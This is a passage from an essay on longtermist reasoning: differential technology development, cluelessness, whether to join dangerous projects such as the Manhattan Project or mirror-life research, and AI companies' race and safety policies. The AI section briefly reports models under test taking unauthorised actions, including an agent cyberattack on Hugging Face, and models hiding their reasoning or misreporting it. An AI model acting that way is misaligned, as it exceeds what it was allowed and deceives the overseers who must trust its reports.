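Correctable technologies are a good choice when people can choose, but a dangerous technology may come anyway. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, recommended differential technological development: slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. He returned to the idea in *Superintelligence*. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development*, later presented it as a principle that governments, philanthropists and companies could use to decide which research to fund or regulate. Sandberg, a co-author of the paper, thinks the Mohists of ancient China may have been the first to try something similar. They taught cities how to withstand sieges, hoping to make wars of conquest impractical.

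The principle depends on how technologies affect each other's risks. Sandberg distinguishes three kinds of protective technology, and the table lists them alongside the dangerous kind.

| Type of technology | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Creates a danger or makes one worse | Nuclear weapons; methods for making a virus more contagious |
| Safety | Changes the dangerous technology itself | Electronic locks on nuclear weapons; carbon capture at a power station |
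| Defensive | Protects people and leaves the dangerous technology as it is | Vaccines against an engineered virus |
| Substitute | Does the same job with less risk | Solar power in place of coal |

Only the relative timing has to change. Suppose a weapon will arrive in thirty years and the defence against it in forty, leaving people unprotected for ten years. They can close this gap without preventing the weapon for ever, by bringing the defence forward ten years, delaying the weapon ten years, or combining five years of each. If they bring both technologies forward by five years, the gap is still ten years, so general progress doesn't shorten the gap unless it speeds up the defence more than the weapon.

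Inoculation against smallpox is an example of a defence that came too late. The disease reached Mexico in 1520. The earliest Chinese record of inoculation dates from 1549, although people may have practised it for centuries earlier. Colonists in Boston first tried it in 1721. Sandberg remarks that there is no strong reason why people had to cross oceans before they learned to inoculate. Had sailors and settlers known the method in 1500, they could have saved an enormous number of lives in the Americas, if they had been willing to use it there.

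Locks on nuclear weapons also came late. The United States had the bomb in 1945 but only began to fit code locks in the 1960s. The armed forces resented them, and officers may have deliberately set some of the codes to all zeros. Safety measures tend to work worse when people add them to a system that developed without them.

Encryption may turn out better. A powerful enough quantum computer could break most of the codes that now protect private messages and bank accounts. In 2024, before anyone had built such a computer, the US government published its first standards for codes that should resist one. This may still be late for some secrets, because a spy can copy an encrypted message now and read it once the computer exists.

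Speeding up protective technology is safer than relying on everyone to hold back from dangerous technology. Suppose ten laboratories each consider a harmful project, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas call this the unilateralist's curse. The same arithmetic helps a good project. If ten funders each have a 70 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that all ten reject it is less than 3 per cent.

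The benefit disappears if the project only looks protective, and the one funder who pays for it may be the one who misjudged it. Sandberg therefore recommends the principle mainly for technologies that act directly on the danger and have measurable results and few side effects. A filter that removes viruses from the air meets these conditions much better than a general improvement in AI.

### When people disagree about which technology is protective

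Some research on dangerous viruses can both protect people and put them at risk. In gain-of-function experiments, scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Supporters hope to learn which natural viruses could cause a pandemic and to prepare vaccines in time. Critics fear the altered virus could escape or somebody could copy the method.

Suppose an experiment would save 100,000 lives if a similar virus appeared naturally, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it will. The expected benefit is 1,000 lives. If an escape would kill ten million people, the experiment does more harm than good once the chance of an escape exceeds 1 in 10,000. Experts have disagreed about the chance of an escape by far more than a factor of ten, so careful people can come to opposite conclusions about whether the experiment is worth doing. The US government paused funding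 for some of these experiments in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017, when it introduced a new system of review.

Differential technology development can avoid part of this dispute. People who disagree about whether to allow the experiments can still agree to fund vaccines that work against a whole family of viruses, or better checks on orders for synthetic DNA, because these defences are useful on either view. Current checks rely heavily on lists of known pathogens, so someone who designs a new pathogen may be able to get past them.

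Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, disagrees that AI alignment research is a clear case of safety technology, even though it aims to make AI do what people intend. He thinks the main danger from AI much more capable than people is the power it gives to whoever uses it, and that this danger would remain even if nobody ever lost control of the AI.

Nielsen begins by claiming that useful and dangerous knowledge come together. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and medicine, and also helped lead to nuclear weapons. An AI that understands biology deeply could cure diseases or help a doomsday cult design a virus. Its developers can train it to refuse the cult, but someone else can remove that training or build a model without it. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars could turn a freely available model into a much better assistant for someone seeking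 pandemic pathogens.

Alignment research also makes AI easier to sell, because customers want a product that does what they ask. Companies then earn more and develop stronger models sooner. Nielsen calls this kind of safety "market-supplied". No customer pays for the controls and institutions that would stop dangerous technologies from spreading, so he thinks people who worry about extinction should work on these instead of alignment.

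Nielsen's readers raised several objections. One accepted his point for much of the alignment research companies already use, but suggested that people could align a very capable AI to refuse to develop technologies that human institutions can't handle. The same reader thought he had neglected the danger from the machines themselves. If AI systems ran most of the world's robots and infrastructure, they could deprive people of food and power without inventing any new weapon.

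Another reader replied that companies are racing to build such AI anyway, and that alignment research is the only organised effort to make the outcome friendly to humans. A third reader thought Nielsen's defences would protect people only temporarily, while a strongly aligned AI could do so permanently. But this reader expected that such an AI would have to dissolve existing institutions, and doubted that governments or companies would allow it.

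Nielsen's argument is strongest against research that companies would pay for anyway. It is much weaker against research that may do little to attract customers, such as methods for detecting whether a model is deceiving its developers. And if both misuse and loss of control could cause a catastrophe, the world needs people working on both.

The size of the two effects also matters. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superhuman AI built in 2022 would have had about a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. Suppose a project lowers the risk by half a point but also brings the AI forward by three months. The lost research time raises the risk by a quarter of a point, so the project is worthwhile. If it brings the AI forward by a year,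 the lost time raises the risk by a full point, and the project does more harm than good.

Whether slowing AI makes people safer depends on the same guess. McAleese assumed that an aligned AI could remove other existential risks, so a delay leaves people exposed to those risks for longer. He estimated that a year of alignment research lowers AI risk by one percentage point, so a year's delay is worthwhile if the other risks add less than that. Ord's figure for pandemics is about 3 per cent over a century, or 0.03 points a year, so delay looks clearly better. But McAleese admitted that his estimate was very uncertain. If it is a hundred times too high, and a year of research lowers the risk by only 0.01 points, delay looks worse.

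Forethought proposes applying the same principle within AI by speeding up applications that help society manage risk. Such tools could improve forecasts, help governments negotiate and check agreements, or detect dangerous DNA orders. Developers can build them sooner by collecting suitable data or building software around existing models, which adds less to dangerous capabilities than building a stronger general model would. On Nielsen's own terms, this seems easier to defend than most alignment research. But a tool that helps ministers plan would also help people plan a coup, so it matters who gets it first.

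### Cluelessness

These disputes are about effects that people have thought of, but Hilary Greaves raised a more general problem in 2016. Almost everything people do has consequences that continue indefinitely, and nobody can foresee most of them.

If someone helps a stranger across a road, a few drivers get home slightly later. This may change when they conceive a child, and so which child is born. That child may grow up to be a tyrant or a great doctor, and will have descendants who also affect the world. The distant consequences of helping the stranger are probably much larger than the immediate benefit.

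Greaves calls cases like this "simple cluelessness" and thinks they needn't worry us. We have no more reason to expect a tyrant if the person helps than if they walk on, so the unknown effects cancel out in expectation and we can decide based on the immediate benefit.

Complex cluelessness is more serious, because people have reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. For example, saving children's lives in a poor country may change the size of its population, and there are arguments both that this would help later generations and that it would harm them. Alignment research is similar if it makes AI safer but also speeds its arrival. The considerations on each side differ in kind, so they do not cancel by symmetry.

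One way to tell whether someone thinks two options are equal or doesn't know how they compare is to add a small benefit to one of them. If the options are exactly equal, an extra £10 for one should settle the choice. But if a funder can't decide between alignment research and pandemic defences, a free £10 book from the alignment charity won't help her decide, because she doesn't know how the two compare.

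Some philosophers say that people should then use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If a project's expected value could be anywhere from minus 5 to plus 8, depending on which reasonable probabilities the funder uses, she can't decide whether to support it from the calculation alone. Others reply that she has to choose anyway, and that her choice will reveal roughly how likely she thinks each outcome is, so she may as well make those judgements openly and try to improve them. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't make her judgements accurate, and it gives her little reason to prefer a speculative plan for AI to a malaria charity if a slightly different guess would reverse the answer.

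Cluelessness is a problem for ordinary charity too, since bed nets also have distant effects. It is a bigger problem for the argument for steering, because nearly all of the value of steering comes from such effects. A donor who gives extra weight to the effects she can foresee has a clear reason to buy bed nets.

### How quickly influence fades

Even when people choose the right direction, later events may undo what they achieved. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2022) models how much this matters. Forecasts become less accurate the further ahead people predict, and Tarsney knew of no collection of forecasts that could show how accurate people are over more than a century, whereas longtermists want to influence what happens over millions of years.

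Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. A public health programme would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative is to spend the money on reducing the risk of extinction over the next thousand years. He assumes, very cautiously, that if everyone alive did nothing else for the whole thousand years, they would raise humanity's chance of surviving that long by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of all that work, so it raises the chance by:

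p = 0.01 × 2 × 10⁻¹² = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴

After the first thousand years, some event may make the grant irrelevant. Humanity might survive thanks to the grant and then die out in a war. Or humanity might die out without the grant, and another intelligent species might evolve and replace it. If such events happen at an average rate of r a year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). At a rate of one in 10,000 a year, the grant has a 90 per cent chance of still mattering after a thousand years and a 37 per cent chance after ten thousand.

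If people stay on Earth and go on living much as they do now, civilisation produces about six billion years of healthy life each year. The expected value of the grant is then approximately:

p × 6 × 10⁹ × ∫ e^(−rt) dt ≈ 0.00012 / r years of healthy life

This exceeds the 10,000 years from the public health programme only if r is below 0.000000012, or less than one such event every 83 million years. Hardly anyone could be confident that r is so low. The result is very different if humanity spreads to other stars, because the population then grows with the volume of space settled.

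| Assumption about the future | The grant does more good if r is below | Average time between such events |
|---|---|---|
| People stay on Earth | 0.000000012 a year | 83 million years |
| People settle other stars at a tenth of the speed of light | 0.000135 a year | 7,400 years |
| People stay in the Solar System, but the grant is 5,000 times as effective and life there is worth 100 times as much | 0.006 a year | 170 years |

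In the second row, Tarsney assumes that each star supports 300 million people on average. A rate of one event every 7,400 years is plausible, though far from certain.

Tarsney then accounts for uncertainty about which future will happen. Suppose there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that people settle the stars and, if they do, a 1 in 1,000 chance that such events come no more than once in a million years. That one-in-a-million possibility would be enough to make the grant worth about 47 times as much as the public health programme. People who simply maximise expected value should therefore accept longtermism, at least for extinction, even though their influence fades over time.

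But nearly all of the value may then come from extremely unlikely outcomes. Tarsney thinks the assumptions that favor the grant could have a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less, though someone more optimistic about reducing extinction risk and settling space could put it above 10⁻⁸. Many philosophers doubt that people should base their decisions on such tiny probabilities, but there is no generally accepted rule for when to ignore them.

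The model gives weaker support for other ways of steering. Tarsney suspects that the effects of reforming institutions or changing values disappear faster than those of preventing extinction, because later generations can undo a reform or introduce it themselves if the first attempt fails. A rule about who may use drug-design models is one such reform.

The model also assumes that the grant makes survival more likely. In a case of complex cluelessness, nobody knows whether it does. If there is a 55 per cent chance that a project raises the probability of survival by p and a 45 per cent chance that it lowers it by the same amount, the expected change is only a tenth of p. Tarsney assumes that life on Earth ends after 500 million years. If people stay on Earth, the grant would then be worth at most 0.6 times as much as the public health programme on his figures, even if nothing cancelled its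 effect before that date. If the chances are 45 and 55 per cent instead, the project is harmful in expectation, and the harm grows with the size of the future.

### Broad improvements and specific plans

People who can't predict something well should make plans that depend less on predicting it, as Beckstead argued in favouring broad measures such as better education. Nobody at the time could have foreseen how the life of Jesus would affect the next two thousand years. The framers of the US Constitution knew their decisions might last, but an outsider who wanted to improve the result would have struggled to say which clause to change.

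Specific plans often need several things to go right. If a plan to license drug-design models needs five steps to succeed, and each has an independent 70 per cent chance, the plan has only a 17 per cent chance. Better schooling doesn't depend on one sequence of events, but its benefits do depend on educated people making good use of what they learn. Beckstead admitted that such indirect effects are very hard to estimate.

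Broad measures also differ in how likely they are to backfire. More general science funding will speed up the development of both viruses and vaccines, and may leave the gap between them unchanged. Measures that help people notice and correct mistakes, such as independent testing, a free press, or courts that can overrule a government, seem safer. They are useful whether the danger comes from AI, a laboratory or something else.

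Poor foresight is a weaker argument for broad measures when the danger is already clear. Hospitals should have masks before an epidemic, and a company should test whether its model can design poisons before letting the public download it. Nobody needs a theory of the distant future to see this. A chemist knows how to run the poison test and will find out within months whether it works.

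## Joining or refusing to build a dangerous technology

The chemist would probably have to work for the company that builds a drug-design model to test it for poisons before the public can download it. Suppose she thinks the company shouldn't build the model. A friend who works there tells her that the company will build it whether or not she joins, so her joining would hardly speed up the work, and that as an employee she could influence what the model refuses to do.

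The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work to support his family, hears of a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he turns it down, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research much more eagerly. Williams expected utilitarians to tell George to accept, and he thought this was a fault in utilitarianism, because utilitarians would weigh George's deepest convictions like any other consideration. People who agree with Williams may refuse such jobs whatever the consequences. For everyone else, the decision depends on several estimates that are easy to get wrong.

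### Where the argument for joining can fail

The friend's argument assumes that someone equally good would take the job if the chemist refused it, and that hiring her won't make rival companies hurry. It also assumes that she would change decisions the other candidate wouldn't, and that she will still want to when the time comes.

The candidate who would otherwise take the job may be less skilled or start six months later. People also misjudge how replaceable they are, as the structural biologists did when they overestimated how often rivals beat them to a result. The mistake grows when many people reason the same way. If a company hires a hundred talented engineers who each believe a substitute would have taken the job, it might still have run out of substitutes had they all refused. Each engineer made little difference individually, although together they may have advanced the project by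 a year.

Having a replacement also limits how much good the chemist can do. If the other candidate would have been just as careful, she adds no safety by taking the job. The argument works well only if the other candidate could do the science about as well as she could but would be a much weaker critic.

A single recruit rarely changes what rival companies do, though a famous scientist might, because investors and other scientists follow her. Someone who starts a new company adds a competitor, and the existing companies may cut their testing short to stay ahead of it.

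Recruits often have less influence inside a company than they expect. Managers can hear out a new engineer's objections and still overrule them. To gain more say, she may first have to prove herself by spending several years making the technology more powerful. Her work would advance the technology from the start, even if she never gained that influence.

Finally, her own judgement may change. Her friends will be colleagues, her savings may be company shares, and each new model will be only slightly more dangerous than the one she has already accepted. It will be hard for her to tell whether these pressures changed her mind or something she learned did, because she will also learn things that outsiders don't know. Before joining, she could write down what would make her leave and give the list to someone who doesn't work there.

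### Comparing joining, abstaining and opposing

We can put rough numbers on the choice. Let one point be a one-in-a-billion change in the probability of an existential catastrophe. Then:

value of joining = d × B − (1 − r) × s − c

Here d is how much more likely the chemist is than her replacement to change an important decision, and B is how much that change would reduce the risk. The term s is the risk her work would add if nobody else did it, and r is the chance that somebody equally good would do it anyway. The last term, c, is the risk she adds by making rivals hurry.

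Suppose the decision is worth 100 points and she raises the chance of getting it right by 10 percentage points, a gain of 10 points. Her work would add 10 points of risk, but there is an 80 per cent chance that an equal replacement would add the same risk if she refused, so her joining adds only 2 points on average. The effect on rivals subtracts another 2 points. Joining is therefore worth 10 − 2 − 2 = 6 points.

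She could instead oppose the company from outside by campaigning for a law worth 200 points. If she raises the law's chance of passing by 2 percentage points, opposing the company is worth 4 points. Abstaining is worth nothing on this scale, although her ordinary drug research would still help patients.

| Estimate that changes | Joining | Opposing | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 0 |
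| An equal replacement is certain | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| An equal replacement has a 50% chance | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| The effect on rivals is 5 points | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| She raises the chance of the right decision by 20 points | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| She raises it by only 2 points | −2 | 4 | 0 |

For an ordinary employee, the estimate of influence usually determines the best choice, because it has by far the widest plausible range. Going from no chance of being replaced to certain replacement changes the value of joining by only 10 points. But a junior engineer might change d by a tenth of a percentage point, while someone with the authority to block a release might change it by 50, a difference of about 50 points in the value of joining. If the other figures stay the same, joining is better than abstaining when d is above 4 per cent, and better than opposing when d is above 8 per cent. A 40 per cent chance that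 the employee will have stopped objecting by the time of the decision reduces d from 10 to 6 per cent, which makes opposing the better choice.

The type of job matters too. Testing for poisons adds much less risk than improving the model, but it may help the company sell its product, as some alignment research may. A founder's effect on rivals can easily be their largest effect.

### Why the most optimistic person acts first

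The people who decide to build a dangerous technology are also a biased sample of those who could, because a harmful project needs only one person who overrates it (the unilateralist's curse). *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) showed that this happens even when everyone involved wants what is best for everyone. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) began with the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner is the person who valued the item most highly and so has quite possibly paid too much.

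Suppose five laboratories could each build something whose true value is −1. Each estimates the value with an independent random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each laboratory has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the project does good, but the chance that at least one of the five makes this mistake is 58 per cent. If each proceeded only when its estimate was above 0.8, the chance that at least one would proceed would fall back to roughly 16 per cent.

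In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think, even when they remain privately convinced. They could share their evidence and take a vote. If they can't talk, each could ask why nobody else has gone ahead.

The leaders of a dangerous project would probably be confident that they could manage the danger even if they couldn't, because people who doubted that it was manageable stayed away. Their confidence is therefore a weak reason to join. The other staff selected themselves in the same way, so asking them won't correct the bias. Someone deciding whether to join would learn more from qualified people who turned the job down.

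When someone refuses, the curse usually makes the refusal less effective, because the project continues as long as anyone is willing to work on it. But some projects need everyone's consent, so the most pessimistic person decides whether they go ahead. If one official can block a useful vaccine, she may do so even though nine of her ten colleagues rightly support it. She therefore has the same reason to consult others as someone who can act alone.

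*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the theory, argues that acting without wider consent has usually been good. This is plausible for dissidents and whistleblowers. The model assumes that people simply follow their own estimates of an action's value, but other people punish dissidents and whistleblowers, so fewer of them act than the model predicts. The historical record is weaker evidence about actions that might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to record a case in which one did.

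### The atomic bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and saw that it might lead to a bomb. He patented the idea and gave the patent to the British navy in 1936 to keep it secret. After chemists in Germany split the uranium atom in December 1938, he asked physicists in other countries to stop publishing on the subject.

Enrico Fermi, working on the same problem in New York, reluctantly agreed to keep his results secret. But secrecy could work only if every leading team cooperated, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, partly because related results had already appeared. In April 1939 it published an estimate of how many neutrons escape when a uranium atom splits, the number that determines whether a chain reaction is possible. Within days, German scientists were telling their government about the military uses.

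A second attempt at secrecy went better. From 1940 American physicists held back many of their papers, including Fermi's measurements of graphite, which can slow the neutrons in a reactor. German physicists measured graphite wrongly, decided it wouldn't work and relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. But Germany never put enough money or people into its nuclear project to build a bomb during the war, so it's unclear how much the secrecy achieved.

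Meanwhile Szilard had changed his approach. In August 1939 he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. Many physicists joined the American project for this reason. Their argument was stronger than the one the chemist's friend gives, because they expected the other builder to be an enemy who would use the bomb, and being second could have meant losing the war.

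They were reasonable to worry but wrong about the facts. By 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war. The United States later employed more than 100,000 people on its own project. The Soviet Union did not test its first bomb until 1949, and it used a design its spies had copied from the American one. Somebody would probably have built the bomb eventually, but without the American project the Second World War would almost certainly have ended first.

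Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he thought only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using a bomb. He later recalled hearing the project's military head, General Leslie Groves, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb, and in December he left. He appears to have been the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience.

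His departure had no visible effect on the bomb. The laboratory had plenty of other physicists, and he had agreed not to tell them why he was going. He thought that many of them stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, while others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan or feared for their careers. The work sped up after Germany surrendered in May 1945. This is a clear historical example of people continuing to work on something after losing their original reason for starting, although some of them had a serious new reason, which was to end the war with Japan sooner.

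Others tried to influence the bomb's use from inside the project. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had fled Germany, joined on condition that he could give senior officials his views before they used the bomb. In June 1945 he and six colleagues in Chicago, including Szilard, sent the government what became known as the Franck Report. They argued that America couldn't keep the secret for long and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to international observers in an uninhabited place.

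Four more senior physicists, including Fermi and the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In August the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Franck was about as well placed as a critic inside a project could hope to be, but he still lost, partly because other insiders gave the opposite advice.

Scientists from the project had more success afterwards. They campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy, and Congress established it in 1946. Rotblat helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Politicians and the public listened to these scientists because they had helped build the bomb. This makes joining somewhat more valuable, but only for people willing to speak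 publicly later.

### Mirror life

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Living things on Earth build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Many scientists expect that biologists will eventually be able to build one, starting with bacteria (Cara, 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*).

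In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. An immune system recognises many invaders by the shapes of their molecules, so it might fail to detect mirror bacteria. The viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check would also have trouble attacking them. If mirror bacteria escaped and found enough food, they could spread through soil and oceans and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. Medicine might save some patients, but nobody would know how to remove the bacteria from the environment.

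Some signatories had hoped to build mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had a project to build one but gave it up after discussing the dangers with colleagues. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, which is known for building bacteria with artificial genomes, also signed. He later said that nearly everyone agreed mirror life was "a very, very bad idea" (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

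The argument that someone else will build it anyway was weak for mirror bacteria, because few laboratories had the necessary skills, no company was waiting to sell them, and the work was far from finished. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) still puts the first mirror organism ten to thirty years away. When the people best able to build something stop this early, they may well delay it by years. Mirror-life researchers also lose little by stopping, because they can study individual mirror molecules without making anything that reproduces.

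Their experience in the field also made the warning more credible. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that the international scientific community has taken up the issue. Researchers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which research should be allowed, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. By the summer of 2026, some scientists were pushing to ban or heavily restrict the research. Glickstein and colleagues wrote their guide, published that November by the research organisation RAND, for officials who might be new to the idea. The scientists changed course quickly, but governments are only starting to consider what to do.

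Some biologists dispute the warning because they doubt that mirror bacteria could survive outside a laboratory, since much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. Those who issued the warning reply that some nutrients have no handedness, and that certain bacteria make their own food from light and carbon dioxide. Other critics think it is too early to regulate a technology that is still so far off.

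The more practical disagreement is about the steps that come before a mirror organism. The body breaks down mirror proteins slowly, so they could be used as long-lasting drugs. A mirror ribosome, the machine that would assemble these proteins, would make such drugs much easier to produce, but it would also bring a mirror cell much closer. A ban on mirror organisms alone would hold back almost no medical work, but it would still allow most of the dangerous preparation. Banning mirror ribosomes as well would be safer, at the expense of more medical progress.

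Restraint will also become harder to maintain as better tools let more laboratories do the work. If five laboratories could build a mirror bacterium and each has a 1 per cent chance of deciding to, the chance that at least one does is about 5 per cent. With a hundred, it is about 63 per cent. The scientists who stopped have gained time, which will help most if governments use it to make rules before many more people can build one.

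### AI companies that fear AI

People who were worried about AI started several of the leading AI companies. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to control the technology. In 2021, former OpenAI employees, many of them concerned about safety, founded Anthropic. Both companies are now competing to build the world's most powerful models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), explained the company's reasons for building AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that staying out would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the existence of a careful company could lower the total risk from AI.

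Amodei wants Anthropic to influence its rivals through what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that others can use them, and it attracts staff who care about safety, which gives rivals a reason to copy it. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they rejected why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

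Amodei admits that although a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this drawback is too great. He argues that Anthropic encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, which he says are still far from adequate. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place, as Amodei concedes.

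In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that the company calling for restraint was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should police itself at all. This is a fair question even if Amodei is sincere, because the company profits from concluding that it should keep building.

The history gives each side some support. Anthropic had a working chatbot by the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI started one anyway when it released ChatGPT that November, so one company's restraint seems to have delayed the race by only a few months. But Anthropic then became a strong competitor, and every strong competitor makes it harder for the others to spend time on testing.

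In 2023 Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links a model's abilities to the precautions it requires. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within about eight months, which is good evidence that companies copy one another's safety practices. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if the required safeguards weren't in place.

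In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it said drew on lessons from the policy's shortcomings. The new version dropped the pledge to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the honesty but thought the company was essentially giving up on firm commitments about releases.

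Pausing alone may have been pointless. But having less careful rivals is a reason to continue at any level of danger, so a company can't use it to decide when to stop. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He gives no test for this, and the people who would have to reach that conclusion have been the most confident of the opposite.

Employees became much more outspoken during 2026. In July, 1,171 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

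Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and published his reasons. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". Two senior colleagues who stayed confirmed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, said the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

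Unlike Rotblat, Coxon explained publicly why he was leaving, and his colleagues' replies gave the public a better idea of what people inside the company believed. Someone who joins may therefore do some good by leaving, if she is free to explain why. She would have to weigh this good against whatever she had contributed to the technology before she left.

OpenAI and Anthropic also took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by models under test, including a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on another AI company, Hugging Face. Nolan attributes these steps partly to pressure from staff. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a much more powerful model.

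In his first essay, published a few days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei said companies must improve their models more slowly. He cited the Hugging Face attack and the growing role of AI in building its successors. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside every leading company, agreeing on limits among companies in democracies, and seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, since the rest depends on other people. In November, Pachocki also called for industry-wide limits. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki suggested measuring models by their perplexity, which is how badly they predict text.

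The day after that report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at both companies, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests the models had been very hard to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Some insiders expected to find a solution, while others thought the companies should stop training new models.

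Staff who speak to journalists may be more worried than their colleagues, but Hubinger and Marks had said similar things under their own names. Some employees also told Mills that executives were out of touch with the danger and might put profit before safety. If these employees are right, many people who joined to influence these companies have less influence than they hoped.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A model can attack other computers or help build a more dangerous successor without ever going on sale.

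It is too early to say whether companies like Anthropic have made the world safer, and the answer depends largely on what happens next. Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous AI from such weak models. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a company might speed up AI early on, help slow it down later, and still do good overall.

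Suppose such a company brought powerful AI forward by a year, and a year of research would have lowered the risk by 0.2 percentage points. If its position now lets it secure a slowdown that lowers the risk by one point, it has done more good than harm. But if it has only a 10 per cent chance of securing the slowdown, the expected benefit is 0.1 points, half the harm. It needs at least a 20 per cent chance to offset the harm. Amodei and Pachocki's public statements make a slowdown somewhat more likely, but both men are asking for cooperation from rivals and governments they don't control.

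Independent evaluators could also change the choice for individuals. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who are based inside the company and have access similar to an employee's. If the chemist could test models for poisons in that role, she would see them before release without helping to make them more capable. She would also work for someone else, so her salary wouldn't depend on the company's success. She would still need the company to act on what she found, or a law requiring it to.

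## How much difference one more person can make

If the chemist joins the evaluators inside an AI company, she will be one of many people trying to make AI safer. LEVERAGE, the last premise in the argument for steering, is about how much one more such person adds.

The chemist should compare her marginal effect on AI's direction with her marginal effect on drug screening. People often mistakenly compare the total importance of a technology with one person's contribution to something else. A friend might tell the chemist that AI matters a thousand times as much as drug screening. Even if he is right, she can't trade all the world's drug screening for control over AI, because she can only choose where she herself works. A doctor makes the same mistake in reverse if he says that medicine has saved hundreds of millions of lives, while one more paper on AI policy would change nothing.

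### Two problems of different sizes

Suppose that N people working on a problem together reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by:

k × ln N

The constant k reflects how serious the problem is and how well it responds to effort. Ord assumed the same logarithmic returns when he divided a field's researchers among topics. Each doubling of the field reduces the risk by about 0.69 × k, and adding one person to a field of N people reduces it by about k/N. The numbers in the table are invented.

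| | Large problem | Small problem |
|---|---|---|
| k | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| People already working on it | 5,000 | 50 |
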